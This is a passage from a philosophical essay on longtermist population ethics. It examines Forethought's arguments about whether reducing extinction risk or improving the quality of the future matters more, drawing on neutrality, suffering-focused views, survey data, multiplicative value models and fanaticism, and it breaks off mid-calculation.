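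- If social norms determine family size, people go on having as many children as before. A population that falls by half stays at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against consumption. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children easier to afford but also makes time away from work more costly. With Alexandrie and Eden's parameters, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%. Above that, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one.

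A war that destroyed half the factories along with half the people would leave wages about the same. In the second and third models, nothing would then push the population back up.

The same reasoning applies to gains. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a programme that saves a life with malaria nets for $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital, so that the extra person doesn't dilute anyone's wealth. Spending $100 this way saves about 0.0022 lives. If the population then stays larger by the same proportion for ever, and the future would otherwise hold 10<sup>24</sup> lives, the programme creates about 2.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> lives per $100. That is over a thousand times as many as Greaves and MacAskill estimated for spending on biosecurity.

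Alexandrie and Eden rightly don't take this figure literally. Nearly all of those 10<sup>24</sup> lives would have to be far from Earth, where the number of people or digital minds may depend on the available energy and matter, not on how many people were alive in the 2020s. In such a Malthusian world, early losses wouldn't permanently reduce the population. Their weaker conclusion still holds: a total utilitarian can't assume that extinction is the only disaster with permanent effects. However, the alternative they describe is a future with more people, which is only one thing that flourishing might mean.

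### If creating happy people counts for nothing

In his book, MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space, arguing that people matter even if they live thousands of miles away or thousands of years from now. Plant objects that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas most people of the far future are "hypothetical", because whether they exist depends on us. It is hard to see how anyone could benefit or harm a person who never exists.

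This thought supports the intuition of neutrality, the view that making existing people happy is good but creating new happy people is neither good nor bad. On this view, extinction is bad mainly for those it kills. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post written when the world had 7.6 billion people, points out that their early deaths would be an enormous harm even without counting future people. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 76 million of those lives in expectation. But Bostrom estimated 10<sup>16</sup> future lives for Earth alone, so neutrality removes all but about a millionth of the loss.

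Neutrality also weakens the case for improving the future, because of the non-identity problem. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so, after a few generations, who exists. In Plant's example, Bob will exist if we enact some policy, and Angela will exist if we don't. Even if Bob's life would be happier than Angela's, the policy isn't better for Angela, who never exists, and it isn't better for Bob if coming into existence can't benefit a person. So if an outcome can be better only by being better *for* someone, lasting improvements to the distant future do no good. The deaths of people now alive then become the main consideration, which would favour survival over flourishing.

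Few people can accept this conclusion, because it also implies that ruining the climate of the year 2300 would be no worse for anyone born then. MacAskill treats this as a reason to reject neutrality, and also gives a smaller example. A woman with a vitamin deficiency can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or take supplements and later have a child who won't. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one must be as good as having the other, yet she clearly ought to wait.

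Wolfendale reports the philosopher Kieran Setiya's reply that having a child and having none may be "on a par" without being precisely equal. Similarly, becoming a philosopher may be neither better nor worse than becoming a poet, but that doesn't make being an unemployed philosopher exactly as good as being an employed one. Drawing on Johann Frick's work, we might say that nobody has to have a child, but anyone who does should give it the better start. We can have a similar duty to whoever comes after us, without knowing who they will be.

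This conditional form of neutrality seems the most plausible, and it nearly reverses the earlier verdict. Setting aside the deaths extinction would involve, it implies that we have no duty to ensure that humanity continues, but do have a duty to make any later lives good. A good future now means one in which the people who exist live well, so an empty galaxy is no loss, and common-sense utopia might leave very little to improve. Someone who holds this view can therefore favour work on the long-run future over work on survival while rejecting most of the essays' reasons for thinking F is low.

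Neutrality doesn't fully protect the interests of the living, either. If extra happy lives make a world neither better nor worse, then a change that seriously harms present people but adds enough happy lives may also be neither better nor worse overall. The philosopher John Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out real harms. Steele (2022) concludes that opponents of longtermism would do better to challenge its empirical assumptions than to rely on neutrality.

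For someone who still accepts neutrality, though, it is an unusually strong objection. Thorstad suggests that it may succeed even if the number of future people is astronomical, which would weaken many other moral objections. Someone who only gives future lives less weight still has to explain why we shouldn't save them at 14 cents each, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for early work on detecting asteroids.

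### Suffering and the sign of the future

Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it bad to create miserable ones. If a happy life adds exactly zero value and a miserable life makes the world worse, a future with a billion happy people and one miserable person is worse than extinction. Greedy neutrality would soften this result, because adding the happy lives could make the two outcomes incomparable despite the miserable one. In his survey *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) also mentions his own argument that this asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

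Other philosophers are more pessimistic. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. Todd May argues that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people inflict so much torment on animals and will probably inflict more. Mogensen adds that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds, which people might regard mainly as tools. In the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth having, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good.

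A less extreme suffering-focused view gives suffering extra weight, so that a future's value is its happiness minus *k* times its suffering. MacAskill puts *k* at around 4 to 10 after allowing for moral uncertainty. A future with ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering would be worth 9 per unit of suffering if *k* is 1, 6 if *k* is 4, and 0 if *k* is 10, which would make it no better than extinction.

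MacAskill suspects, though he is "far from certain", that work to capture the upside usually has priority over work on s-risks, which are risks of astronomical amounts of suffering. He expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of great evils, and he notes that many people who tried to reduce s-risks concluded they had no idea what would help. Since s-risks lower the quality of the future, people who worry most about suffering would also work on quality, but they would focus on preventing cruelty and threats and have little interest in making good lives better.

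The scale may not work for a strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, because there may be no future better than extinction to give the value 1. Even on this view, human extinction might not be the best outcome. Mogensen observes that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare distantly related animals, whose suffering would continue with nobody left who could reduce it.

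All these views bear on MacAskill and Trammell's assumption that F is positive. Raising S by 0.01 changes the value of the future by 0.01 × F, and raising F by 0.01 changes it by 0.01 × S. Because S is a probability and can't be negative, improving quality helps whatever the sign of F, while raising the chance of survival helps only if F is positive. If F were −0.05, raising S from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the value of the future from −0.04 to −0.045.

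The sign can also differ between the average future and the futures that people rescue. In Forethought's example of a world that may be well run or badly run, suppose that F is 23% in the first case and −3% in the second, so that the average is still 10%. A rescued world is still badly run with probability 95%, so its expected quality is

0.95 × (−3%) + 0.05 × 23% = −1.7%.

MacAskill accepts in a note that averting a catastrophe could be bad in this way even when the future as a whole is good in expectation. Anyone unsure whether averting catastrophe is good or bad therefore has a strong reason to prefer work on quality. Anyone who used this reasoning to justify causing extinction would also have to set aside the rights of everyone alive, which the model leaves out.

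### Reasons to continue and duties to the living

Some reasons to want humanity to continue have little to do with total wellbeing. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine living to a normal age but knowing that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. He argued that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose much of their point, and that what we value now therefore depends on people living after us, even people we will never meet.

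*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) argues that we have reason to sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning value for its own sake. Frick contrasts this with the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. On his view, someone can be neutral about each additional happy person and still think extinction would be a terrible loss.

Both reasons favour survival. Neither gives much support to settling distant galaxies, since a population of a few billion could carry on our projects and preserve what is valuable about humanity. Both require the future to meet some standard of quality, because a permanent tyranny that stamped out art and inquiry would preserve the species but little else that Scheffler and Frick care about. But many ordinary futures would meet that standard.

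Contractualists, who judge an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it, have narrower grounds for thinking extinction wrong. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons: the people who would never be born, the loss of rational life and civilisation, the pain and death of existing people, and psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. If everyone became infertile, for example, extinction would be wrong on this view because of the last generation's grief, not because no one would live after them.

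Special obligations to the present generation also usually favour survival, as MacAskill says. An extinction this century would kill our families and fellow citizens, while better use of other galaxies would do nothing for them. But these obligations don't put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. Thorstad lists reparative duties, which are owed to the victims of past wrongs, among the claims that might come before both kinds of longtermist work. Plant says that pandemics, wars and dangerous AI already give us reason to act without any appeal to the far future. If so, concern for the living may be enough to justify much of the work on survival, and the disputed ethics matters mostly for deciding how much more to do.

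### Strange successors

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader challenged Moorhouse on a different point. The essays describe people modifying themselves and their descendants, and beliefs spreading through evolutionary pressure. The reader asked, if our successors will be so unlike us, shouldn't we expect the future to be neutral on average?

Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely. He described several coherent ways to stay hopeful. Someone may want whatever is truly valuable, or whatever they would value after ideal reflection, and trust that the processes guiding the future will lead to it. Someone else may hold roughly today's values but need only their own part of the universe to go well, provided that nothing repugnant happens elsewhere. A third person may want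 things that other groups would give up very little to provide, and expect to get them by trade. Moorhouse thinks these positions are weaker than they look but "not totally doomed".

The challenge is less damaging than it first seems. An average of zero could mean that nearly all strange futures are worthless, in which case they would count as failures to survive in the model, and S would be much lower than people suppose. It could also mean that very good and very bad futures cancel out. Survival would then be worth nothing on average, but shifting the odds towards the good futures would be worth a great deal.

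Moorhouse thinks a deeper disagreement lies behind the question. Some people hold what he calls a "humanity forever" view, that a great future must have recognisably human values. They might find a future run by AI successors empty even if those successors reflected carefully and did nothing offensive. Others, including Dan Faggella with his idea of a "worthy successor", think a great future must differ radically from the present, perhaps in who lives there as well as in what they value. The two sides can cooperate to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe but still disagree profoundly about what should come next.

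Mogensen helps to explain why they disagree. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value will ask how closely future minds and bodies resemble ours, and may count replacement by radically alien descendants as a kind of extinction. Someone who cares about the values that govern the future will ask how the change came about. On this second view, there is no limit to how strange our descendants may become, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". The second test seems better, since some of our own values are no doubt mistaken, but it is much harder to apply because nobody has a settled account of which changes in values are improvements.

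Wolfendale is unusually comfortable with the idea of a strange future, but worries about a uniform one. He asks why, if the aim is to maximise wellbeing, we shouldn't design one ideal bearer of it and fill the universe with copies. He thinks such a universe would lack the diversity and novelty that make life worth continuing. He would rather see humans travelling between the stars, digital minds living in simulations and AIs pursuing their own inscrutable pleasures.

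### How ordinary people judge extinction

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him about the two wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. They asked each person to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers classed people who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

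The researchers randomly assigned the British and American participants to one of five versions. Besides the original, one version replaced humans with zebras, another replaced death with sterilisation, and a third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity, if it avoids extinction, lives for a very long time in a world better in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression. The Oxford students saw only the original and utopia versions, as did a separate group of 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

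| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and overlook the long run. This fits the higher figures when the victims are zebras or when people are sterilised and nobody dies, although the effect of sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample. The researchers attribute the further rise from the reminder version to the utopia version to the quality of the future.

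Quality probably explains much of that rise, but the utopia version also states that humanity does recover and have a long future, which the reminder presents only as a possibility. A cleaner test would hold recovery and length fixed and vary only how good life is, including mediocre and bad futures. An earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers gives some independent support for the role of quality. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction, with a correlation of 0.51.

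Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, while 7% and 9% thought it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first reason is closer to Frick's concern than to a concern for total wellbeing. When Americans ranked eight social problems, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

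None of this can settle which moral view is correct, and neither study asked people to choose between making survival more likely and making the future better. The utopia that changed so many answers was also modest by Forethought's standards. It had no war, crime or sadness, but Schubert and colleagues did not specify how many people lived in it, whether they had settled other stars, or how they treated animals and digital minds.

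## How a rich and free society could still miss most of what was possible

The size of the flourishing problem depends mostly on F, and the best reason to think F could be high is the example of common-sense utopia. In Forethought's description, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they prefer, "all wonderfully happy". They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many different groups and cultures. Science keeps advancing without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

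It is hard to believe that such a society is missing more than half of the possible value. This reaction probably comes from a view Forethought calls "easygoing liberalism", which holds that what matters is that people can live the lives they want, so wealth and freedom are more or less enough. If this view is right, ordinary economic and technical progress might take us close to a best feasible future without anyone aiming at it.

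MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance that humanity dies out in a few hundred years. Extinction that far off would kill nobody now alive, which helps to isolate the judgement about value. Their own intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but they think this intuition is mistaken. That commits them to judging common-sense utopia less than about a tenth as valuable as the best possible future.

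### Wrongs that whole societies overlooked

Since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank by birth. Many of these people, sometimes including the victims, did not see these practices as wrong. Forethought says that prevailing moral beliefs, rather than a shortage of resources, kept the practices going. Greater wealth alone would therefore not have ended them.

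Many people believe something comparable is happening now. Forethought points to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, whose suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million killings a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Cosmopolitans, who give foreigners the same weight as compatriots, point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and socialists object to extreme inequality and alienated work. Forethought also notes that many past societies would be aghast at our loss of honour, loyalty and warrior virtues.

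These views contradict one another, but if any one of them is right, the present world contains a moral catastrophe. Forethought takes the term "moral catastrophe" from a paper by the philosopher Evan Williams and uses it for any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame.

However, a large loss can still be less than half. Suppose someone thinks a society contains a terrible wrong, but would refuse a gamble with equal chances of extinction and of the same society without the wrong. By the definition of the scale, that person thinks the wrong reduces the society's value by less than half of what it would be without the wrong.

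The description of common-sense utopia also rules out preventable child deaths, ruined ecosystems and factory farms. The remaining complaints are mainly religious and conservative, and perhaps about inequality. A world with grave faults can be close to an excellent one, just as a person whose only serious problem is chronic pain may need only one cure to have a nearly ideal life. History shows that people can overlook serious wrongs in their own society, but the argument still needs examples of wrongs that could survive in this utopia.

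### Four errors that abundance would not correct

The clearest way a rich and free society might fall short is by staying small. If value grows with the number of good lives, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to our solar system. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might never notice the shortfall, since a larger society wouldn't make any of them better off.

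Even a society that used every galaxy would have to decide how many people to create and how well off each should be. Suppose the same resources could support either a million people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a billion people at 1 each. On the total view, the small population is worth 100 million and the large one a billion, so choosing the small one loses 90% of the value. On a critical-level view that subtracts 2 from each life, the small population is worth 98 million and the large one minus a billion, which is far worse than extinction. Variable-value views, which combine total and average wellbeing, can also favour the small population.

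Digital minds, which could come to outnumber biological ones, raise a similar problem. If people own them as they now own software, the minds may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they don't suffer. Anyone who cares about total wellbeing would count that as a loss, possibly of most of the value in the future. Other views would object even if the minds were happy:

- If death is bad in itself, switching off a digital mind or greatly altering it may count as a death, and this could happen on an enormous scale.
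- If nobody may own a being with moral status, the arrangement is wrong however much the minds enjoy their work.
- If inequality is unjust in itself, so is a permanent division between human owners and digital property.

Giving digital minds full political rights carries the opposite risk. Their population could grow much faster than ours, so they might soon hold most of the votes and control most of society. People who think human values are distinctively important could see almost everything worthwhile disappear, though others might see no loss at all. A society could make either mistake through false moral beliefs or indifference. It could also adopt a convenient factual belief, such as that digital minds are mere tools, perhaps on the advice of AI systems with biased training.

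Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference theorists think that wellbeing is getting what one wants. Today the choice between these theories mostly makes little practical difference, because money, health and education usually improve lives on all three. But a civilisation that can design new kinds of minds could produce some of these goods without the others. It might fill the universe with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow, which an objective-list theorist might regard as the loss of almost everything of value. Or it might create rich lives of effort, love and achievement, which a hedonist could regard as a huge waste of resources that would have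 supported far more bliss.

The last of the four errors concerns who gets the resources outside our solar system. Forethought expects the first waves of settlement to capture nearly everything anyone will ever be able to use, partly because settled star systems may be easy to defend. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to take a resource keeps it indefinitely. That could leave most of the universe to a tiny group, which would be a disaster for anyone who values a diversity of ways of life. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive would give many of them to people who have no use for them, would waste them or would do harm with them. Some environmentalists, and some people who put preventing suffering first, would want to leave most of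 space as a permanent nature reserve. People who think a planet of flourishing people is better than bare rock would think the reserve wasted most of what was possible.

Letting people choose between bliss and a life of struggle and achievement is a good liberal reply to part of this. But free choice among existing people cannot determine how many new people there should be, what preferences to build into a new mind, or who should own an empty galaxy. These are the cases in which a happy society could lose the most value without anyone complaining.

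How much these failures matter depends on one's moral view. Someone who accepts the conditional form of neutrality can ignore the empty galaxies, but not the treatment of digital minds, because those minds would exist.

Forethought also mentions errors about trade-offs between happiness and suffering, bans on valuable goods, sameness, inequality, discounting, decision theory, the possibility that we live in a simulation, infinite value, and fixing values before reflecting on them. MacAskill has since addressed sameness in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, which develops a theory of population ethics that gives value to variety.

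Discounting shows how expensive a small error can become. A society that gave each year 2% less weight than the one before would make every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit in order to make the year 2100 better by one unit. On its own reckoning, the losses would add up to only about 0.44 units, even if civilisation lasted another million years. (Forethought's version starts the losses in 2250, which makes them about 1.2 units, slightly too many for the example to work.)

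Dividing resources evenly between competing answers can protect a society less as the number of questions grows. With one question and two possible answers, each answer gets half the resources. With five such questions, there are 32 combinations of answers, and each gets about 3%. If only one combination is worth much, a society that hedges this way loses nearly all the value it could have achieved.

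### Value as a product of factors

Forethought's simple model of why great futures might be rare uses the same multiplication. The future receives a score on each of *N* factors, such as the treatment of digital minds or the choice of population. Each score is independent of the others and equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The value of the future is the product of the scores.

A single very low score makes the product low, even if the other scores are high. Forethought gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021. Similarly, someone with good health, money and friends but severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best.

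The scores are independent, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, (1/2)<sup>*N*</sup>. With five factors, the mean is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034 and half fall below 0.009, while one in a thousand exceeds 0.48. Forethought calls 0.48 the value of the best feasible future in this example, but its own definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64.

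A mostly-great future is therefore one with a product above 0.32. For five factors, the probability that the product exceeds *x* is

1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *t*<sup>3</sup>/6 + *t*<sup>4</sup>/24), where *t* = −ln *x*.

At *x* = 0.32, this means about 0.6% of futures are mostly great. With one factor, the share would be 50%. The average future has about 5% (0.031/0.64) of the value of a best feasible one, so F is about 0.05, one of the values used earlier to compare survival with flourishing.

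### Changing the assumptions

Forethought offers this as a toy model, and nobody has measured any of the factors. It is still useful for showing which assumptions make F low. The table gives results for several versions of the model, each relative to its own 99.99th percentile.

| Version of the model | F | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.50 | 50% |
| Two independent factors | 0.25 | 16% |
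| Three independent factors | 0.14 | 4% |
| Five independent factors | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Ten independent factors | 0.009 | 0.08% |
| Five factors that always have the same score | 0.17 | 13% |
| Five independent factors, fifth root of the product | 0.44 | 35% |
| Five independent factors, average instead of product | 0.55 | 62% |

The five factors are probably not independent, because the same people and institutions would make many of the decisions. A society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds too. If all five factors always have the same score *U*, the value is *U*<sup>5</sup>, which has a mean of 1/6. *How to Make the Future Better* points out that this is more than five times the mean for independent factors, even though each factor has the same average as before.

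MacAskill draws from this the uncomfortable implication that one decision-maker might produce a better future on average than many, even if that person did somewhat worse on each issue. In the five-factor model, a ruler who got the same score on every factor, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to about 0.72, would do as well on average as five independent decisions with scores from 0 to 1. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but says it needs great care, given the "terrible track record" of centralised power.

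The model also makes such a ruler look safer than he would be, because no score can fall below zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post on the series, calls the lack of negative futures a major mistake. Its examples are spreading suffering wildlife across the universe, denying moral consideration to digital beings and punishing wrongdoers excessively. A better version would subtract the harms separately instead of allowing negative scores, since two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. A ruler who was wrong about everything could then leave a future much worse than extinction.

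The number of factors matters even more. The same post argues that with hundreds of them, an average future could have 10<sup>−20</sup> of the value of a near-best one, which would make work on flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. This doesn't follow from the model. A mean of about 10<sup>−20</sup> takes only 66 factors, but a best feasible future would then be worth only about 5 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, because even a one-in-ten-thousand future would do badly on many of them. F would therefore be about 0.003. A commenter on the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse wondered whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In this case, those futures, which are better than the supposed best feasible one, would account for roughly 95% of the expected value, so the scale would no longer be a sensible guide.

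Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same discussion. If the value of the future depends on very many factors, we will still get most of them wrong after any improvement we make. We might raise the future's value from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> of the optimum, a tenfold gain that is still tiny compared with what is possible. Far more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining reliably lead people to good answers. In those worlds, Shulman argued, preventing a disruption such as a permanent dictatorship is very valuable.

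MacAskill replied that this is right for a hundred factors but may not be for five. He also suggested working on the cases in which society gets all but one factor right. If four of the five factors score 0.9, raising the fifth from 0.5 to 1 increases the value from 0.33 to 0.66. If the other four score 0.5, the same improvement increases it only from 0.03 to 0.06. The argument for quality is therefore strongest if great futures depend on a few factors and we can expect to do well on most of them.

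Multiplication is the hardest assumption to justify. It suits some pairs of factors, since a population's total wellbeing is the number of people times their average wellbeing. But a society with a little less equality and much more knowledge might be just as good as one with the reverse. If goods can fully replace one another, the average of the scores is a better measure than the product, and 62% of futures are then mostly great.

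F can be high even if failure on a single factor makes the future worthless. In the original model, a future with a random score on one factor and perfect scores on the others loses half its value on average. Taking the fifth root of the product reduces that average loss to a sixth of the value. A zero on any factor still makes the future worthless, and the ranking of futures doesn't change, but the share of mostly-great futures rises from 0.6% to 35%.

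These two versions differ only in how they value gambles. If a future scores 0.5 on all five factors, the plain product makes having it for certain about as good as a 5% chance of a best feasible future and a 95% chance of extinction. The fifth root makes it about as good as a 55% chance of a best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction. Listing more possible errors doesn't show which judgement is right, so the fragility of great futures doesn't establish a low F unless we can also say how much value each error would remove.

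### Why utopia seems within reach

Forethought also tries to explain why common-sense utopia would seem nearly ideal even if it were not. People often believe that their lives would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, such as a better job. When they get it, they adjust their expectations and find something else to want, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Forethought suggests that we might make the same mistake about whole societies. If we lived in a future that now seems nearly perfect, we might see how much better things could be, and then do so again after the next improvement.

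Forethought acknowledges a limit to this comparison. People on a treadmill notice that they want more, but the inhabitants of a mediocre future might be completely content. They might have engineered their own preferences, or the missing value might consist of people who were never born.

The treadmill is also weak evidence about which judgement is mistaken. Someone who becomes restless a year after a promotion may have judged the job more accurately when they were satisfied with it, and may now be restless only because they habitually want more. Similarly, if people in common-sense utopia came to think that it fell far short of what was possible, we would need a reason beyond their dissatisfaction to believe them.

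Judgements about particular cases are a large part of the evidence for any ethical theory. The total view itself gets much of its support from intuitions, such as that an extra happy life makes the world better. It would be arbitrary to count those and ignore the intuition that common-sense utopia is better than a 10% chance of something greater. That intuition counts against any theory that implies otherwise, even if we can explain how it might have arisen.

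Still, people are poor judges of very large quantities. Forethought notes that when researchers ask people what they would pay for charitable projects, the answers often vary little with the scale of the benefit. We can imagine a free and happy society fairly well, but not billions of galaxies full of such societies, or experiences far better than any humans have had. So the intuition is stronger evidence that common-sense utopia would be wonderful than that little more was possible.

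## Which theories of value make a near-best future hard to reach

Whether the future could be much better than a common-sense utopia depends largely on how value grows with the size of a civilisation. On some theories, a happy society around a single star achieves most of the possible value, while on others it achieves almost none. Forethought calls a theory *easygoing* if many likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and *fussy* if few are.

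The exact test uses a probability distribution over the ways the future could go, assuming that civilisation survives and that people make no more serious effort than they do today to promote the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. A theory is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on this distribution, for example below 1%. The model that multiplies five independent scores is fussy, since only 0.6% of its futures are mostly great. The version with three scores, at 4%, is slightly more easygoing. The test excludes greater effort because it measures how small a share of possible futures is mostly great, and people might still reach one of those futures by aiming for it.

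### Value that grows with resources

On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources well used, without limit. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. At large enough scales, each region of space and time adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere. About 20 billion galaxies are within our reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of a best feasible future. (This assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use.)

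Linear views are fussy because a near-best future requires civilisation both to use most of the reachable resources and to put them to nearly the best use. The second condition is demanding if the best uses are far better than ordinary ones. The two shortfalls also multiply, so a civilisation that used 70% of the reachable resources and got 70% of the possible value from each would achieve 49% of the total, just short of a mostly great future.

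Value could also grow without limit in other ways. On a superlinear view, doubling the resources more than doubles the value, so settling space slightly faster could justify a high risk of extinction. On an unlimited sublinear view, each galaxy adds less value than the one before, but total value has no upper limit. Forethought sets both views aside because it considers superlinear views very implausible and thinks that unlimited sublinear views combine most of the problems of linear and bounded ones.

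In a note, MacAskill considers why a utilitarian might care less about using every galaxy. The utilitarian might try to produce infinite value, or to cooperate with civilisations too distant ever to contact, by working out what they would do in return. A civilisation might use the best opportunities for either project first, and so gain less from each additional galaxy. But it would have to aim at something very unusual to succeed, so a near-best future would still be hard to reach.

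### The case for a limit on value

Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia around a single star. Almost everyone finds this hard to accept. The utopia would occupy one of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach, so it scores about 10<sup>−22</sup> on a linear view, even if it uses that star perfectly. The gamble scores at least 0.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is almost 10<sup>17</sup> times as much.

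*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) uses "fanaticism" for the principle that, for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is even better. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the alternatives to this principle are also unattractive. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

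Each exchange looks like a bargain. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability below one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

- A *reckless* theory accepts that the last ticket is better than the first.
- A *timid* theory holds that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
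- A *non-transitive* theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

For anyone who ranks prospects by expected value, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether value has a limit. If it has none, then for any probability *p*, however small, some prize is more than 1/*p* times as good as the sure thing, so a chance *p* of that prize is better. If value has a limit, giving up some probability for a larger prize eventually stops being an improvement. Suppose that *x* more years of happy life have the value *x*/(*x* + 1,000), so that a thousand years take a person halfway to the limit. Suppose also that the person starts with one certain year, and that each exchange multiplies the years by ten but lowers the probability by 0.1%. The first six exchanges are improvements and lead to a million years with probability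 99.4%. The seventh is not, because ten million years would be only 0.09% better than one million, which is too little to make up for the lower probability.

Recklessness has problems besides the strangeness of the final ticket. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on for ever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who has just won any prize, however large, should want to trade it for a new ticket. The game is then better than any of its possible results, which seems absurd. Beckstead and Thomas show, without relying on expected values, that every reckless theory must either accept something like this or deny that if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

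Reckless theories also give overriding importance to infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. They could build an extremely good finite utopia, but if their theory is reckless, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to seeking an infinite one until they are certain it is impossible. So there are good reasons to want a limit on value besides wanting common-sense utopia to rate highly.

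### A limit on the value of the whole universe

The most natural bounded view applies the limit to everything of value anywhere. Forethought thinks this view is not easygoing, because the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so everything humanity could ever do would change the total only slightly. A curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so within the range that humanity can affect, value would grow almost in proportion to resources. The view might be easygoing if a small civilisation could bring the total close to the limit by itself.

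According to Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), the observable universe has about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as we can reach, and the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. The whole is therefore at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach. Suppose that the rest is as valuable per galaxy as our part could be, that the curve has the form *x*/(*x* + *k*), and that the rest has already brought the total halfway to the limit. Using half of our reachable resources would then add 50.1% of the value that using all of them would add, so the value we add would be almost exactly linear in the resources we use.

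The argument does depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that the value of the universe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/*k*</sup>, and that other civilisations already contribute an amount *B*. Adding *x* then increases the total by

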